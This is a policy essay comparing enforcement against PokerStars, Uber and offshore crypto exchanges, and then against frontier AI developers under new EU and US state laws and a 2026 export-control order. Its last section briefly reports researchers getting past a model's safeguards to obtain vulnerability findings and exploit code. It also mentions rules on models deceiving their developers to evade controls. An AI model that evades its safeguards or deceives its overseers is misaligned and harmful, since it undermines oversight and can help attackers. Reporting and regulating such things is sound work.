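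New Jersey approved the company in September 2015. Its 89-page report, quoted in Card Player's *New Jersey Regulators Release PokerStars Report*, gave reasons including the federal penalties and the "complete and irrevocable separation of the previous owners". The American settlement with Binance required less separation, because it let Zhao keep his shares, and his influence reportedly still troubled European officials in 2026.

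But new owners did not guarantee good controls. New Jersey's report also credited Amaya with "a robust compliance and control environment", but the SEC (2023) found that from May 2015, four months before the approval, until May 2020, the company paid about $8.9 million to consultants in Russia without adequate accounting controls, partly to help get poker legalized there. Emails indicated that some of the money covered New Year's gifts, including gifts to Russian officials. PokerStars' later owner, Flutter, paid $4 million without admitting or denying the findings. The case did not involve American players, and New Jersey was unlikely to have found payments that had only just begun.

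PokerStars has operated legally in New Jersey for a decade, longer than any offshore exchange has been under supervision after a settlement. Flutter has since merged PokerStars' American business into FanDuel, its US betting platform (Chaffin, 2026, *Flutter Consolidates PokerStars Outside U.S., Creates Network*). By October 2026, PokerStars on FanDuel was taking much of the US player base from other operators in a stagnating market (PokerNews, 2026, *PokerStars on FanDuel Bucks Trend as US Online Poker Market Stagnates*).

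The people who had built PokerStars did well financially. The sale price was more than six times the 2012 settlement, and by then PokerStars and Full Tilt together held most of the world's real-money online poker market. PartyPoker had obeyed the 2006 law and lost its lead. Swiss police arrested Isai Scheinberg in 2019, and he pleaded guilty the next year to running an illegal gambling business. A federal judge fined him $30,000 and gave him no further jail time (Brush 2020, *PokerStars Founder Avoids More Jail Time After Plea*).

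### Uber and London's short licenses

Uber was the best-known practitioner of regulatory entrepreneurship, but it hid some of its rule-breaking. In March 2017 the New York Times revealed that Uber had used software called Greyball to identify suspected inspectors and show them a fake version of the app, so that they couldn't catch a ride and issue a fine. Ordinary riders still saw the real cars. Greyball served roughly the same purpose as Binance's relabeled user data.

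Uber usually entered cities without permission, but London was an exception. Uber got a five-year license there in May 2012, according to its law firm, Hogan Lovells (2020). Transport for London (TfL), which regulates the city's taxis and minicabs, must decide at each renewal whether an operator is "fit and proper".

| Date | Decision | Length of license |
|---|---|---|
| May 2012 | TfL grants Uber's first license | 5 years |
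| September 2017 | TfL refuses renewal | |
| June 2018 | Court grants a license on appeal | 15 months, with conditions |
| September 2019 | TfL grants a temporary license | 2 months, with more conditions |
| November 2019 | TfL refuses renewal | |
| September 2020 | Court grants a license on appeal | 18 months |
| March 2022 | TfL grants a license | 2½ years |
| September 2024 | TfL grants a license | 2½ years, to March 2027 |

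TfL's reasons for refusing to renew Uber's London licence in 2017 included misleading information that Uber had given TfL and the High Court about how bookings worked. TfL also cited the use of Greyball in other countries where directors of the London company had responsibilities, according to Brick Court Chambers' *Chief Magistrate grants Uber London probationary licence* (2018).

Uber replaced its founder and chief executive, Travis Kalanick, with Dara Khosrowshahi that summer. By the 2018 appeal, Uber accepted that the refusal had been justified, according to the Mayor of London (2018). It had asked for a five-year license and accepted a 15-month probationary one. The Associated Press (2018) reported that a lawyer for London's taxi drivers warned of an "Uber in sheep's clothing". TfL no longer opposed a license, but it tested Uber's evidence in court.

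The conditions resembled a light monitorship. TfL's *Uber London Limited licensing decision* (2019) lists an independently verified report every six months, three new non-executive directors, 28 days' notice of changes to the operating model, and arrangements for reporting possible crimes to the police.

During the probation, TfL found that a change to Uber's systems had let unauthorized drivers put their own photos on other drivers' accounts and pick up passengers under those drivers' names. This happened on at least 14,000 trips, all of them uninsured, and TfL had already revoked the license of one of the unauthorized drivers. Dismissed and suspended drivers had also been able to open new accounts. TfL's *Uber London Limited found to be not fit and proper* (2019) acknowledged that Uber had fixed some of these problems and was dealing with TfL openly. TfL refused the license because it did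 not trust Uber to prevent similar failures when Uber next changed the app.

Uber's new management seems to have changed how the company treated its regulator before it fixed the software. Greyball was a deliberate deception, while the photo problem looks like carelessness, and a company can stop lying fairly quickly without becoming good at checking who is driving. Exchanges face a similar difficulty, since a new chief executive can promise to report suspicious customers long before staff can find them.

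Uber kept operating in London throughout because the law lets an operator continue until its appeals end. The court also judges whether the company is fit at the time of the hearing, so Uber could fix its systems after the refusal and use the fixes as evidence. In September 2020 Judge Tan Ikram found Uber fit and proper despite its "historical failings", and said the test was "not a test of perfection", according to Local Government Lawyer's *Uber and the fit and proper person test*. A refusal under these rules works as a deadline for fixing problems, which is frustrating if the aim is to punish a company, but it did get the driver checks improved. TfL then granted the 2022 license itself, The Independent reported.

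The license that TfL granted in 2024 is still in force and runs until March 2027, according to TaxiPoint's *Uber secures new TfL London operator's licence until March 2027* (2024). TfL has now given Uber two long licenses in a row, after four and a half years in which none ran longer than 18 months. Uber has always had another renewal to behave well for, so its record in London doesn't show what it would do without that pressure. But TfL published its 2019 findings, and outsiders know far more about Uber's failures on probation than about what Binance's monitors have found.

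### Customers as bargaining power

Both companies already had customers who would be disappointed if a regulator acted against them. When Uber won its 2020 appeal, it had 3.5 million customers and 45,000 drivers in London, according to a news report that CIMPLE reposted. TfL knew that refusing a license would not stop any rides that week, which may have made it easier to be strict.

PokerStars left New Jersey in 2011, so it had fans there but no current players. The state later kept it out for nearly two years, even though a casino that had chosen PokerStars as its partner was losing money from the delay and the state's online poker revenue was shrinking. New Jersey could wait because the delay mostly hurt people who wanted the service back, rather than people still using it.

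With two million French customers, Binance was in a position closer to Uber's, but it had no license to protect while it argued its case. Its advantage was that it could try to keep serving Europeans from outside Europe, whereas Uber needed cars in London to serve customers there.

### Changing the rules instead of meeting them

Uber succeeded most through new laws written around its business. Taxi rules in most American cities limited who could carry passengers for money. In 2013 California created a separate legal category for ride-hailing apps, with its own insurance and background-check requirements, and within a few years nearly every state had a similar law. Some of these laws took authority over ride-hailing away from city governments that had tried to restrict Uber. Uber then complied with the new rules, which were much lighter than the taxi rules it had broken.

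It did this again with employment law. A 2019 California law would have made many app drivers employees. Uber, Lyft and several delivery companies spent more than $200 million on Proposition 22, a ballot measure to keep drivers as contractors with some guaranteed pay and benefits. Voters approved it in 2020.

This can reasonably be defended, since old taxi rules often protected license holders from competition, millions of people preferred the new service, and elected legislators and voters changed the rules in public. But the companies lobbying for the new rules already had riders and money, partly from ignoring the old ones, and a firm that had waited for permission would have had neither.

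Uber got less of what it wanted in Britain, where the Supreme Court ruled in 2021 that its drivers were workers entitled to the minimum wage and paid holidays. Uber had fought the claim for years and called such a rule unworkable for its business. But it began providing the minimum wage and paid holidays within weeks and kept operating, so it could evidently afford to comply.

Poker companies also wanted new laws, and New Jersey passed one, but legalizing the game did not give PokerStars a license. The state could still examine each applicant's past, so PokerStars had to change owners to benefit from the law. Offshore exchanges have received pardons and now deal with a friendlier Justice Department, but US law still requires them to register, check customers and report suspicious transactions. Uber's record is a better guide to what a grow-first company does when it can change the law itself.

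## Which enforcement tools changed behavior

PokerStars left the United States within days of losing its domains and bank accounts. Binance went on serving people in Japan for more than five years after Japan first warned it in public. The two companies differed, but so did the pressure on them. Across the exchanges, the poker sites and Uber, authorities used nine tools:

| Tool | Main cases | Outcome | Evidence | Strength |
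|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warnings | Binance in Japan and Malta | None, or a move elsewhere | Binance served Japanese customers until late 2023 | Strong for Binance, thin for others |
| Fines | BitMEX, Binance, KuCoin, OKX | No working control clearly due to the fine | All four brought in identity checks before they paid | Weak, because fines came with other terms |
| Charges against individuals | BitMEX, Binance, KuCoin | Faster working controls at BitMEX | BitMEX moved its identity deadline up by three months | Moderate for speed, weak for lasting effect |
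| Removal of founders | PokerStars, Binance, KuCoin | Near to lasting compliance at PokerStars, mixed elsewhere | PokerStars' owners sold and left; KuCoin promoted an insider and lost its Austrian business | Moderate |
| Monitors | Binance | Some working controls | Staff traced money to Iran, but managers reportedly stopped the inquiry | Moderate; the monitors' reports are secret |
| Compliance consultants | BitMEX, OKX | Unknown | No published results | Very weak |
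| Denial of market access | India, New Jersey, the EU | Registration by some firms, market exit by others | Binance and KuCoin registered in India within five months | Strong on getting firms to apply, weak on what they do next |
| Licensing | Uber in London, FTX in Japan | Working controls on whatever the regulator checks | FTX's Japanese customers got their money back; Uber fixed its driver checks | Fairly strong |
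| Seizure | Garantex, BTC-e, PokerStars | Closure and a successor, or market exit | Grinex took over Garantex's customers within weeks | Strong |

There is little evidence of lasting compliance. PokerStars in New Jersey comes closest, but it still needs a license to operate there. Among the exchanges, only BitMEX has been free of American supervision for more than a year, but outsiders can't inspect its controls.

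Seizure and denial of access got the quickest responses because they cut off revenue immediately. Fines come years later and leave the business running, and their effect is the easiest to calculate.

### The arithmetic of fines

In 1968 the economist Gary Becker proposed that people decide whether to commit a crime by weighing the gain against the punishment multiplied by the chance of receiving it. His model probably fits companies better than it fits most criminals, since companies employ people to make this kind of calculation.

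Suppose an exchange gains G by ignoring a rule and pays a penalty of F if the authorities catch it, which happens with probability p. Its average profit from ignoring the rule is G − pF, which is positive whenever p is below G/F. If the penalty is twice the gain, for example, breaking the rule is profitable on average as long as the chance of being caught is under one half.

| Exchange | Gain from American customers (G) | Penalty (F) | Delay pays if the chance of punishment is below |
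|---|---|---|---|
| Binance | $1.61 billion | $4.3 billion | 37% |
| KuCoin | $184.5 million | $297.4 million | 62% |
| OKX | $420.3 million (the forfeiture) | $504.7 million | 83% |
| BitMEX, with its 2025 fine | $155 million | $230 million | 67% |
| BitMEX, after the pardon | $155 million | $130 million at most | 100% |

By this measure, BitMEX came out ahead after the pardon even though it was caught. The OKX figure is the least certain because it rests on the assumption that the gain equaled the forfeiture.

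KuCoin forfeited its whole gain and also paid a fine, and OKX did the same if the assumption holds. When a firm does both and the fine is k times the gain, the threshold for deterrence is a 1/(1 + k) chance of punishment. KuCoin's fine was 61% of its gain and OKX's was 20%. To deter a company that puts its chance of punishment at one in five, prosecutors would need a fine of four times the gain on top of forfeiture, far more than any exchange paid.

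Binance's settlement, with a threshold of 37%, looks much harsher than the other two partly because about $900 million of it was for trades between Americans and Iranians. Those trades had earned Binance very little, and KuCoin and OKX did not plead guilty to sanctions violations. Without the $900 million, Binance's threshold rises to about 47%. OKX's 25% discount for cooperation had a smaller effect, raising its threshold from 79% to 83%.

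All these figures probably overstate the gain from delay in two ways. They count revenue before costs, and they assume the exchange would have lost every American customer by obeying the law. An exchange that had registered in 2017 and checked identities would have kept some of them. The true gain is what the exchange earned minus what it would have earned legally, which nobody has estimated.

The chance of punishment is even harder to estimate. All four exchanges were eventually punished, so the chance now looks high for a large, famous exchange. Founders had less reason to expect that in 2017. According to ICIJ, several agencies supervise an American bank's controls against money laundering, but the IRS's small-business division does this for crypto exchanges, and the IRS's inspector general found that the division had struggled to do it. A founder who expected to stay small might reasonably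 have put the chance well below 37%.

### What the arithmetic leaves out

The largest omission is market share, which the companies kept after settling. If that share has a lasting value of V, delaying compliance is profitable whenever the probability of being caught, p, is below (G + V)/F, where G is the other gain from delay and F is the penalty. Once V exceeds F − G, delay is profitable even for a firm certain to be caught.

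For OKX, F − G is the $84.4 million fine, about a third of 1% of its $25 billion valuation in 2026. If serving Americans illegally added more than that to OKX's value, the company gained by doing it. For Binance, F − G is a more serious $2.7 billion, but Binance also had a much larger lead to protect.

Delay also helps the offender. Binance collected the fees in question between 2018 and 2022 and settled in late 2023, about three years later on average. If a company earns 10% a year on the money it keeps, a three-year delay raises its threshold by a third, from 37% to about 50%. Growing exchanges often earn more than 10%, which would raise the threshold further.

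BitMEX's pardon removed a fine that the company had not yet paid, so a firm that expects a friendlier president has a reason both to break the rules and to drag out its case.

Becker generally preferred fines to prison, since a fine moves money from one party to another while prison is a loss for both sides. But he also noted that people who like taking risks respond more to a higher chance of punishment than to an equal percentage increase in its severity. Founders who put their savings into an unlicensed exchange probably like taking risks, so regular inspections would deter them more than one very large settlement.

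Prison is also a penalty a company can't pay out of its revenue, but the American cases hardly tested whether it changes behavior. Zhao got four months, and no BitMEX founder went to prison.

### Escalating from warnings to closure

Ian Ayres, a law professor, and John Braithwaite, a criminologist, proposed a different approach in their 1992 book *Responsive Regulation*. They pictured enforcement as a pyramid, with persuasion and warning letters at the base, then civil penalties, then criminal penalties, and license suspension and revocation at the top. They argued that a regulator should start at the bottom, move up when a firm resists and come back down when it cooperates. They expected most firms to settle near the base because firms would know that harsher penalties could follow.

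India sent notices to the offshore exchanges, quickly moved to blocking their websites, and then fined and registered the firms that came forward. New Jersey also left PokerStars a way to return to its market.

American agencies skipped the intermediate steps of the enforcement pyramid. A US authority had contacted Binance by May 2018, but no federal agency publicly sued it until almost five years later. The agencies also could not use the pyramid's top sanction, revoking a license, against exchanges that had never held one.

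On November 6, 2026, FinCEN ordered American financial institutions to stop processing transfers involving the exchange MEXC, which it tied to sanctions evasion by Iran, North Korea and Russia (Newsroom America, *FinCEN Cuts MEXC Global Off From U.S. Financial System*, 2026). The ban starts on December 10 (Bureaucracy Times, *Inside the $16.7 Billion Crypto Pipeline Treasury Says Helped Russia Evade Sanctions*, 2026), so its effect on MEXC is still unknown.

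The pyramid's weakness in industries like this one is that its gentle first steps take time, which the offshore exchanges wanted most. Ayres and Braithwaite wanted regulators to begin gently because most firms are willing to cooperate, and starting with punishment makes willing firms defensive. Binance, however, became the world's largest exchange about eight months after its launch. A regulator that spends a year sending polite letters to such a firm may then find that closing it would hurt millions of customers. A short, fixed deadline for each step, as in India, avoids much of this problem.

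### Fake trading on licensed and unlicensed exchanges

Each case history concerns a single company, so they can't show whether licensed exchanges behave better in general. *Crypto Wash Trading* (Cong, Li and colleagues, 2021) makes a wider comparison, covering 29 exchanges from July to November 2019. Wash trading means buying from yourself to make a market look busy. The study counted exchanges as regulated if they had a license from New York's financial regulator. Less than 1% of crypto trading that year took place on regulated exchanges.

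Cong and colleagues looked for fake trades with three tests:

- In many kinds of genuine data, about 30% of numbers begin with a 1 and fewer than 5% with a 9. Invented numbers often break this pattern, which is called Benford's law.
- People tend to trade in round amounts, so real trades cluster at sizes such as 100 or 500 units.
- Very large trades normally become rarer at a predictable rate as their size increases.

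The licensed exchanges passed the tests. Among the unlicensed exchanges, the better-known group failed more than 20% of the tests and the more obscure group failed more than 60%.

One estimate of fake volume relies on software's tendency to generate trades in odd, unrounded amounts. It uses the ratio of unrounded to rounded trades on licensed exchanges as a baseline and counts any excess of unrounded trades elsewhere as fake. By this estimate, fake trades made up 77.5% of volume on the average unlicensed exchange.

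Exchanges benefited from faking trading volume because customers used websites that ranked exchanges by volume. An exchange that faked 70% of its volume climbed about 46 places.

The gap between the two groups is too wide to be chance, but licensing may not have caused it. Honest firms may be more willing to apply for a license, though firms that had spent heavily to get one also had more to lose, which would be an effect of licensing. The 77.5% estimate depends on the assumption that honest trading looks alike everywhere, so it is too high if legitimate trading software was more common offshore. The first three tests don't depend on this assumption. Wash trading is also a different offense from skipping identity checks, and an exchange could commit one without the other.

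Older exchanges and those with more users faked less. That leaves open the possibility that firms clean up as they grow, whatever regulators do.

### Criminal money after the guilty pleas

The Coin Laundry, a 2025 investigation by ICIJ and 37 media partners, tested whether Binance and OKX still received criminal money after pleading guilty. The best evidence concerns Huione, a Cambodian financial group that Chinese crime gangs used to launder the proceeds of online scams. FinCEN declared Huione a "primary money laundering concern" on May 1, 2025.

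Huione had published some of its wallet addresses in its financial reports. ICIJ traced payments in Tether's dollar-linked coin from three of them to customers' deposit addresses at Binance and OKX. It then checked that those deposit addresses passed at least 99% of their money on to wallets belonging to one of the two exchanges. Anyone can repeat the work with the same public data.

| | Binance | OKX |
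|---|---|---|
| Period | July 13, 2024 to July 17, 2025 | February 24 to July 22, 2025 |
| Received from Huione | At least $408 million | At least $226 million |
| Part received after FinCEN's finding | $77 million | $161 million |
| Daily average before the finding | About $1.1 million | About $1.0 million |
| Daily average after the finding | About $1.0 million | About $1.9 million |

Based on ICIJ's totals, Binance received slightly less per day after the US government named Huione, while OKX received nearly twice as much. The periods before and after the naming both came after the companies' guilty pleas, when Binance had monitors and OKX had its consultant.

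Binance and OKX both pointed out that an exchange cannot refuse a crypto deposit. It can, however, freeze the money once it arrives, close the account and report the customer. Outsiders can't see whether either company did so, because those steps are recorded internally. ICIJ thought it unlikely that they blocked much, since Huione kept sending about the same amount. That inference is fair, because a launderer whose money keeps getting frozen will usually go elsewhere.

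OKX said it had restricted some accounts before FinCEN's May finding. It paused all dealings with Huione only after the Treasury finalized a ban on October 14, 2025, and after ICIJ had sent it questions. FinCEN's *Imposition of Special Measure Regarding Huione Group* (2025) forbids American institutions from keeping certain accounts for the group. The binding rule seems to have prompted the full pause when the May finding had not, though the reporters' questions may have contributed.

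Binance responded the day ICIJ published, saying its direct exposure to illicit money had dropped by at least 96% since early 2023 and that only 0.007% of its volume in June 2025 was directly linked to illicit wallets. Chainalysis, whose data Binance relied on, then said that it had not done the analysis and that Binance had left out categories including hacked funds, according to ICIJ's *Tracing firms say Binance's clean up claims left out key crime stats*. Binance replied that it had been open about the limits and that the data still showed a large improvement.

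Binance may well be right that things have improved, since it started from a worse position than almost any other exchange. But it measures criminal funds as a percentage of trading volume, which makes the share look tiny because customers can trade the same coin many times. The $408 million from Huione was about 0.002% of what Binance traded in 2023, but it was still a large sum for one money launderer.

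### What happens when a monitor leaves

*Crime and Punishment*, a study of how federal prosecutors settle with companies, noted that there was little evidence on which kinds of settlement change a company's later conduct. The best evidence on monitors is in Gallo, Lynch and Tomy's *Out of Site, Out of Mind* (2023). They collected 193 agreements from 2001 to 2019 in which the Justice Department deferred or dropped the prosecution of a publicly listed company. About a third required a monitor.

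One study compared how violations, from fraud to pollution, changed at companies with a monitor and at companies without one. While the monitor was in place, monitored companies committed 18% to 25% fewer violations than the others, or roughly 8 to 12 fewer at a typical firm. After the monitor left, violations returned to their earlier level.

Prosecutors don't assign monitors at random, and they tend to choose the worse cases. To account for this, Gallo and colleagues matched monitored and unmonitored companies with similar agreements and governance, and found that the two groups had followed the same trend beforehand. Monitoring also depended partly on which administration was in office, which has little to do with how a given company would have behaved. They considered whether regulators might leave monitored companies alone, but environmental inspectors visited those companies as often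 as before.

Firms seem to relapse because their habits never changed. Gallo and colleagues used software to measure how managers talked about ethics and compliance when answering investors' questions on calls. The managers' language improved during the monitorship, but the improvement then faded. Monitoring also cost about 2% of net income, and monitored firms later filed fewer patents. Both effects give managers a reason to drop the new practices. The changes lasted longer where the monitor had done similar work before or stayed longer, which supports FinCEN's five-year term at Binance over the Justice Department's three-year term.

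Binance differs from these companies in that it is private, its founder still owns it, and it pleaded guilty, whereas the study covered only companies that avoided a conviction. Its monitors also concentrate on money laundering and sanctions, which may make them more effective than a monitor who has to cover every kind of offense. Even so, the result gives little reason to expect that Binance would still be behaving well in 2030 if its monitors reported favorably in 2027.

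### Washington eases off

American policy changed sharply in April 2025, when Todd Blanche, then deputy attorney general, sent prosecutors a memo titled *Ending Regulation By Prosecution*. He disbanded the Justice Department's National Cryptocurrency Enforcement Team and told prosecutors not to charge crypto firms with registration or money-laundering-program offenses unless the defendant knew of the requirement and willfully violated it. The department would still pursue criminals who used crypto, but the memo, as quoted by ICIJ, said it "will not pursue actions against the platforms that these enterprises utilize".

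The SEC retreated as well. In May 2025 it dismissed the securities suit it had filed against Binance in June 2023, on terms that bar it from bringing the same claims again. It also dropped its cases against Coinbase and Kraken.

A retreat like this can show whether compliance lasts, since a firm that had changed only out of fear could now relax. Several changes have survived. None of the four exchanges has announced a return to accounts that require only an email address. BitMEX says it still bars Americans, and there are no reports that Binance has readmitted them to its main exchange. OKX serves them through a registered company. Binance and OKX also obtained more licenses abroad in 2025.

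Other evidence is worse. Huione's deposits at OKX sped up that spring, and Binance dismissed the investigators who had followed money to Iran.

The controls that survived were mostly the ones other governments also demand. Europe, India and Dubai all expect identity checks, so an exchange that dropped them to please American opponents of regulation would lose its licenses there. Governments have a harder time seeing whether exchanges act on what the checks find, and the record on that since April 2025 is poorer.

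Washington did not withdraw completely, either. The memo's willfulness test would not have saved Binance, BitMEX or OKX from prosecution, because all three knew that they were supposed to register or check customers. Binance's monitors stayed, Paxful pleaded guilty that December, and by September 2026 prosecutors were investigating Binance again. They wanted to know whether it had knowingly allowed the prohibited trades, according to *Binance under US investigation for alleged Iran sanctions violations*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post. Enforcement against Binance, the largest exchange, therefore eased for about seventeen months but never stopped entirely.

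### Other reasons to change

Enforcement was not the only thing happening to these companies, and the dates should make anyone careful about crediting it:

| Exchange | Identity checks for new customers | First federal charges or lawsuit | First US settlement or plea |
|---|---|---|---|
| BitMEX | August 2020 | October 2020 | August 2021 |
| Binance | August 2021 | March 2023 | November 2023 |
| OKX | About November 2022 | February 2025 | February 2025 |
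| KuCoin | August 2023 | March 2024 | January 2025 |

Every exchange began its checks before federal authorities charged or sued it, so the fines can't have caused the checks, except as a threat. Investigations are a more likely cause. BitMEX and Binance knew that American authorities were asking questions, and New York's attorney general had sued KuCoin five months before it began its checks. It is unclear whether OKX knew it was under investigation in late 2022.

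International rules also tightened in June 2019, when the Financial Action Task Force extended its global anti-money-laundering standards to crypto firms. Governments began writing those standards into law. Even without American prosecutors, any large exchange would have faced rules on identifying customers in most of its markets within a few years.

Commercial motives pushed in the same direction. Banks want to know that an exchange checks its customers, and large investors won't put money into a company that may be indicted. But a firm can try to meet these demands by only appearing to comply. BitMEX lied to a foreign bank to get an account, according to McDermott Will & Schulte, and Binance misled a financial institution about its sanctions controls. Commercial pressure therefore works only if banks and investors verify what exchanges tell them.

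Growth also encourages firms to comply, because a leading exchange has more to lose from a scandal than a start-up does and can afford a compliance department. This is one reason it is hard to credit prosecutors alone for Binance's identity checks. The effects of growth and prosecution may not be separable, since prosecutors tend to go after firms that have become large.

Maturity is a poor explanation for changes that require an exchange to give up its best customers. Binance gave up Customer A only while negotiating its settlement. Maturity also does not explain why Binance registered in India within five months of receiving a notice.

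## What AI developers are now required to do, and how they have responded

Unlike the offshore exchanges, which broke duties that FinCEN had put in writing years earlier, frontier developers (the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models) had almost no safety duties while they were growing. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 and had about 700 million weekly users by August 2025, when the European Union's first duties for makers of such models took effect. California's duties followed in January 2026.

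### Promises before laws

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, promised the White House that they would test models for dangerous abilities before release. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish safety frameworks explaining how they would assess and limit severe risks from their models. That August, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give the US standards agency, NIST, access to major new models before and after release. Those agreements did not provide for public transparency, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*.

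The promises had some effect, since OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had all published frameworks by the end of 2025. But a company could rewrite its framework or ignore it without penalty. California's legislature found in the text of SB 53 that "not all developers are providing reporting that is consistent and sufficient" (AGORA, *California SB 53*, 2025).

### Four laws

| Law | When it applies | Main safety duties for the largest developers |
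|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Duties from August 2025, enforcement from August 2026 | Test the most advanced models, reduce severe risks, report serious incidents |
| California SB 53 | January 2026 | Publish a safety framework and follow it, report critical incidents within 15 days |
| New York RAISE Act | January 2027 | Publish a safety framework, report critical incidents within 72 hours |
| Illinois SB 315 | January 2027, with audits from 2028 | Similar to California's, plus a yearly independent audit |

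The EU rules cover any company that offers a general-purpose AI model in the EU, wherever it is based. The European Commission could not enforce them for the first year (Soares, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, 2026). Since August 2, 2026, it has been able to demand documents, evaluate models, order corrections and impose fines, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026).

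The maximum fine is 3% of a company's worldwide turnover in the previous year or €15 million, whichever is higher. Under the European Commission's *Article 101*, the Commission can also fine a company for withholding information, giving misleading answers or refusing access to a model. It must first share its preliminary findings and hear the company's reply. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine. It is doubtful whether the Commission has enough people to use these powers. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a finding by the think tank Pour Demain that the AI Office's planned staff and budget look inadequate.

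California's SB 53 covers developers that train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, and its heaviest duties fall on those with over $500 million in annual revenue. These companies write their own safety frameworks but are legally required to follow them. Within 30 days of making a material change, they must publish the new version and a justification. These rules prevent a company from quietly dropping a promise, but they also give its lawyers a reason to keep promises vague.

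The incident rule is narrow. Theft of a model or loss of control over it counts only if someone is hurt. Deception by a model to get around its developer's controls counts only if it happens outside a test designed to provoke it and materially raises the risk of a catastrophe. A catastrophe means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. A break-in by an AI agent to another company's servers might not qualify if no one was injured.

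Large developers must also send the state regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally. The public can't see these summaries or the incident reports, because the law exempts both from public-records requests. California will publish anonymized incident totals each year, starting in 2027.

Lawmakers weakened the bill before passing it. An early version would have required outside audits from 2030, according to a California Assembly analysis. Amendments also cut the maximum penalty from $10 million, according to a later California Legislature analysis. The final law does not require audits and caps penalties at $1 million per violation, which only the attorney general can seek.

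Illinois has since restored the audits. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes the Illinois law as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers. The audits start in 2028, so nobody will know for some time whether auditors can test a developer's safety claims or only check its paperwork.

### What the maximum fines amount to

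At the end of November 2026, OpenAI's revenue was running at about $50 billion a year, Fortune reported. Measured against that rate, the penalties look like this:

| Penalty | Maximum | Time OpenAI takes to earn it |
|---|---|---|
| California, per violation, and New York, first violation | $1 million | About 10 minutes |
| California's original proposal | $10 million | Under 2 hours |
| EU, at 3% of turnover | $1.5 billion | About 11 days |

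The state fines are small even for the smallest company subject to them. For a developer with $500 million in annual revenue, a $1 million fine is 0.2% of the total, and the share falls as the company grows. A prosecutor could allege several violations, but it would take about 1,500 in California to match the EU maximum.

The EU's maximum fine is also lower in practice than the table suggests, because the Commission bases it on the previous year's turnover. The Next Web reported that OpenAI's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was almost three times what it had been a year earlier. For a company growing that fast, a fine of 3% of last year's turnover is about 1% of this year's. The Commission can also restrict access to the European market, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, and this power is probably a stronger threat than the fine.

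### Who signed the European code

In July 2025 the European Commission published a voluntary code of practice with chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. A company that signs can show that it complies with the AI Act by following the code, while other companies have to do so another way. *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, published by the Commission, lists 21 companies that signed the whole code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. DeepSeek and Alibaba, two leading Chinese developers, are not on the list.

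Elon Musk's company xAI signed only the safety and security chapter of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI (Reuters, *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security*, 2025). Meta refused to sign. Its chief global affairs officer, Joel Kaplan, said the code contained "measures which go far beyond the scope of the AI Act" (Kroet, 2025).

Signing is weak evidence that a company accepts oversight, because it reduces paperwork, the Commission takes a signatory's commitments into account when it sets a fine, and in 2025 enforcement was still a year away. Meta's refusal to sign is not a breach, and the company still has to meet the underlying law. xAI's decision to accept the safety chapter but reject the one on copyright is more revealing. xAI may have split them this way because most large developers already had a safety framework, whereas the copyright rules could limit the data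 they train on.

### The first alleged breach in California

In December 2025, shortly before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a framework written for the law. Other large developers already had frameworks, so the law mainly tested whether they would follow them.

In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had not followed its own framework when it released its new coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex. Fortune (2026) reported that the framework called for special safeguards against deceptive or rogue behavior in models with high cybersecurity risk. OpenAI had put the model in that category but, the group said, appeared to have released it without the safeguards.

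OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework, though it admitted that the wording was "ambiguous". It said the extra safeguards were needed only when high cyber risk was combined with an ability to act autonomously over long periods, and it had explained this in the safety report published with the model. OpenAI may have meant this all along, but a written framework constrains a company very little if the company can settle an ambiguity on the day it releases a model. California's attorney general does not appear to have brought a case.

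### The government makes Anthropic withdraw two models

In June 2026 the US Commerce Department used export controls, rather than any of these laws, to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models. This is the most forceful action against a frontier developer so far. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026), published by Lawfare, describes what followed as a de facto licensing system.

President Trump signed an executive order on AI on June 2. According to WilmerHale's *New Executive Order Addressing Early Government Access to Frontier AI Models* (2026), its main element was a voluntary framework for examining the cybersecurity implications of new models before release. De Mooy explained in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (2026) that developers would give the government access up to thirty days beforehand. The order expressly disclaimed mandatory licensing.

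Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 a week later, on June 9. Both used the same underlying model, but Fable had strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos had fewer and was available only to selected partners for defensive cybersecurity work.

At 5:21 p.m. on June 12, Anthropic received an order to suspend access to both models for every foreign national, including its own foreign employees, wherever they were. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) said the letter gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reported that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent the letter.

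The cause was a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way past Fable's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says older and weaker models, including competitors', could do the same. The company had an interest in that conclusion, and the government has not published its own evidence. Anthropic also said Mythos could find and exploit vulnerabilities better than all but the most skilled human experts, so officials who heard that someone had got past the safeguards on the public version had reason to act before they knew how serious the problem was.

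Their legal basis was weaker. An essay in the Harvard Law Review called export-control law a "strained fit", partly because the Commerce Department's export bureau had said that potential access to information is not the same as releasing it. The department might instead have put the models on its list of controlled items, but the category meant for AI models came from a Biden-era rule that the Trump administration rescinded in May 2025.

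Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* criticized the order as arbitrary, because the government acted after release and without agreed thresholds for danger. The administration was already in court over the Defense Department's attempt to label Anthropic a "supply chain risk", so outsiders could not tell whether officials were worried about security or punishing a company they disliked.

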